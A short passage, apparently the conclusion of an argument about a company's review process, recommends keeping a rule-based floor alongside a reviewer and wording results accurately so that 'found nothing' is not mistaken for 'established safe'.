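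The objection is a good reason to avoid describing the floor as detection, but it does not justify removing it. Removing the floor would not help the company find hidden problems, and it would let the reviewer clear cases that the rules had caught. The company should adopt the floor and keep its existing checks, at least until it has measured what they catch that the reviewer does not. It can also report that "the reviewer found nothing in 988 cases", which is accurate, instead of "988 cases passed review", which invites readers to assume that someone has established they are safe.
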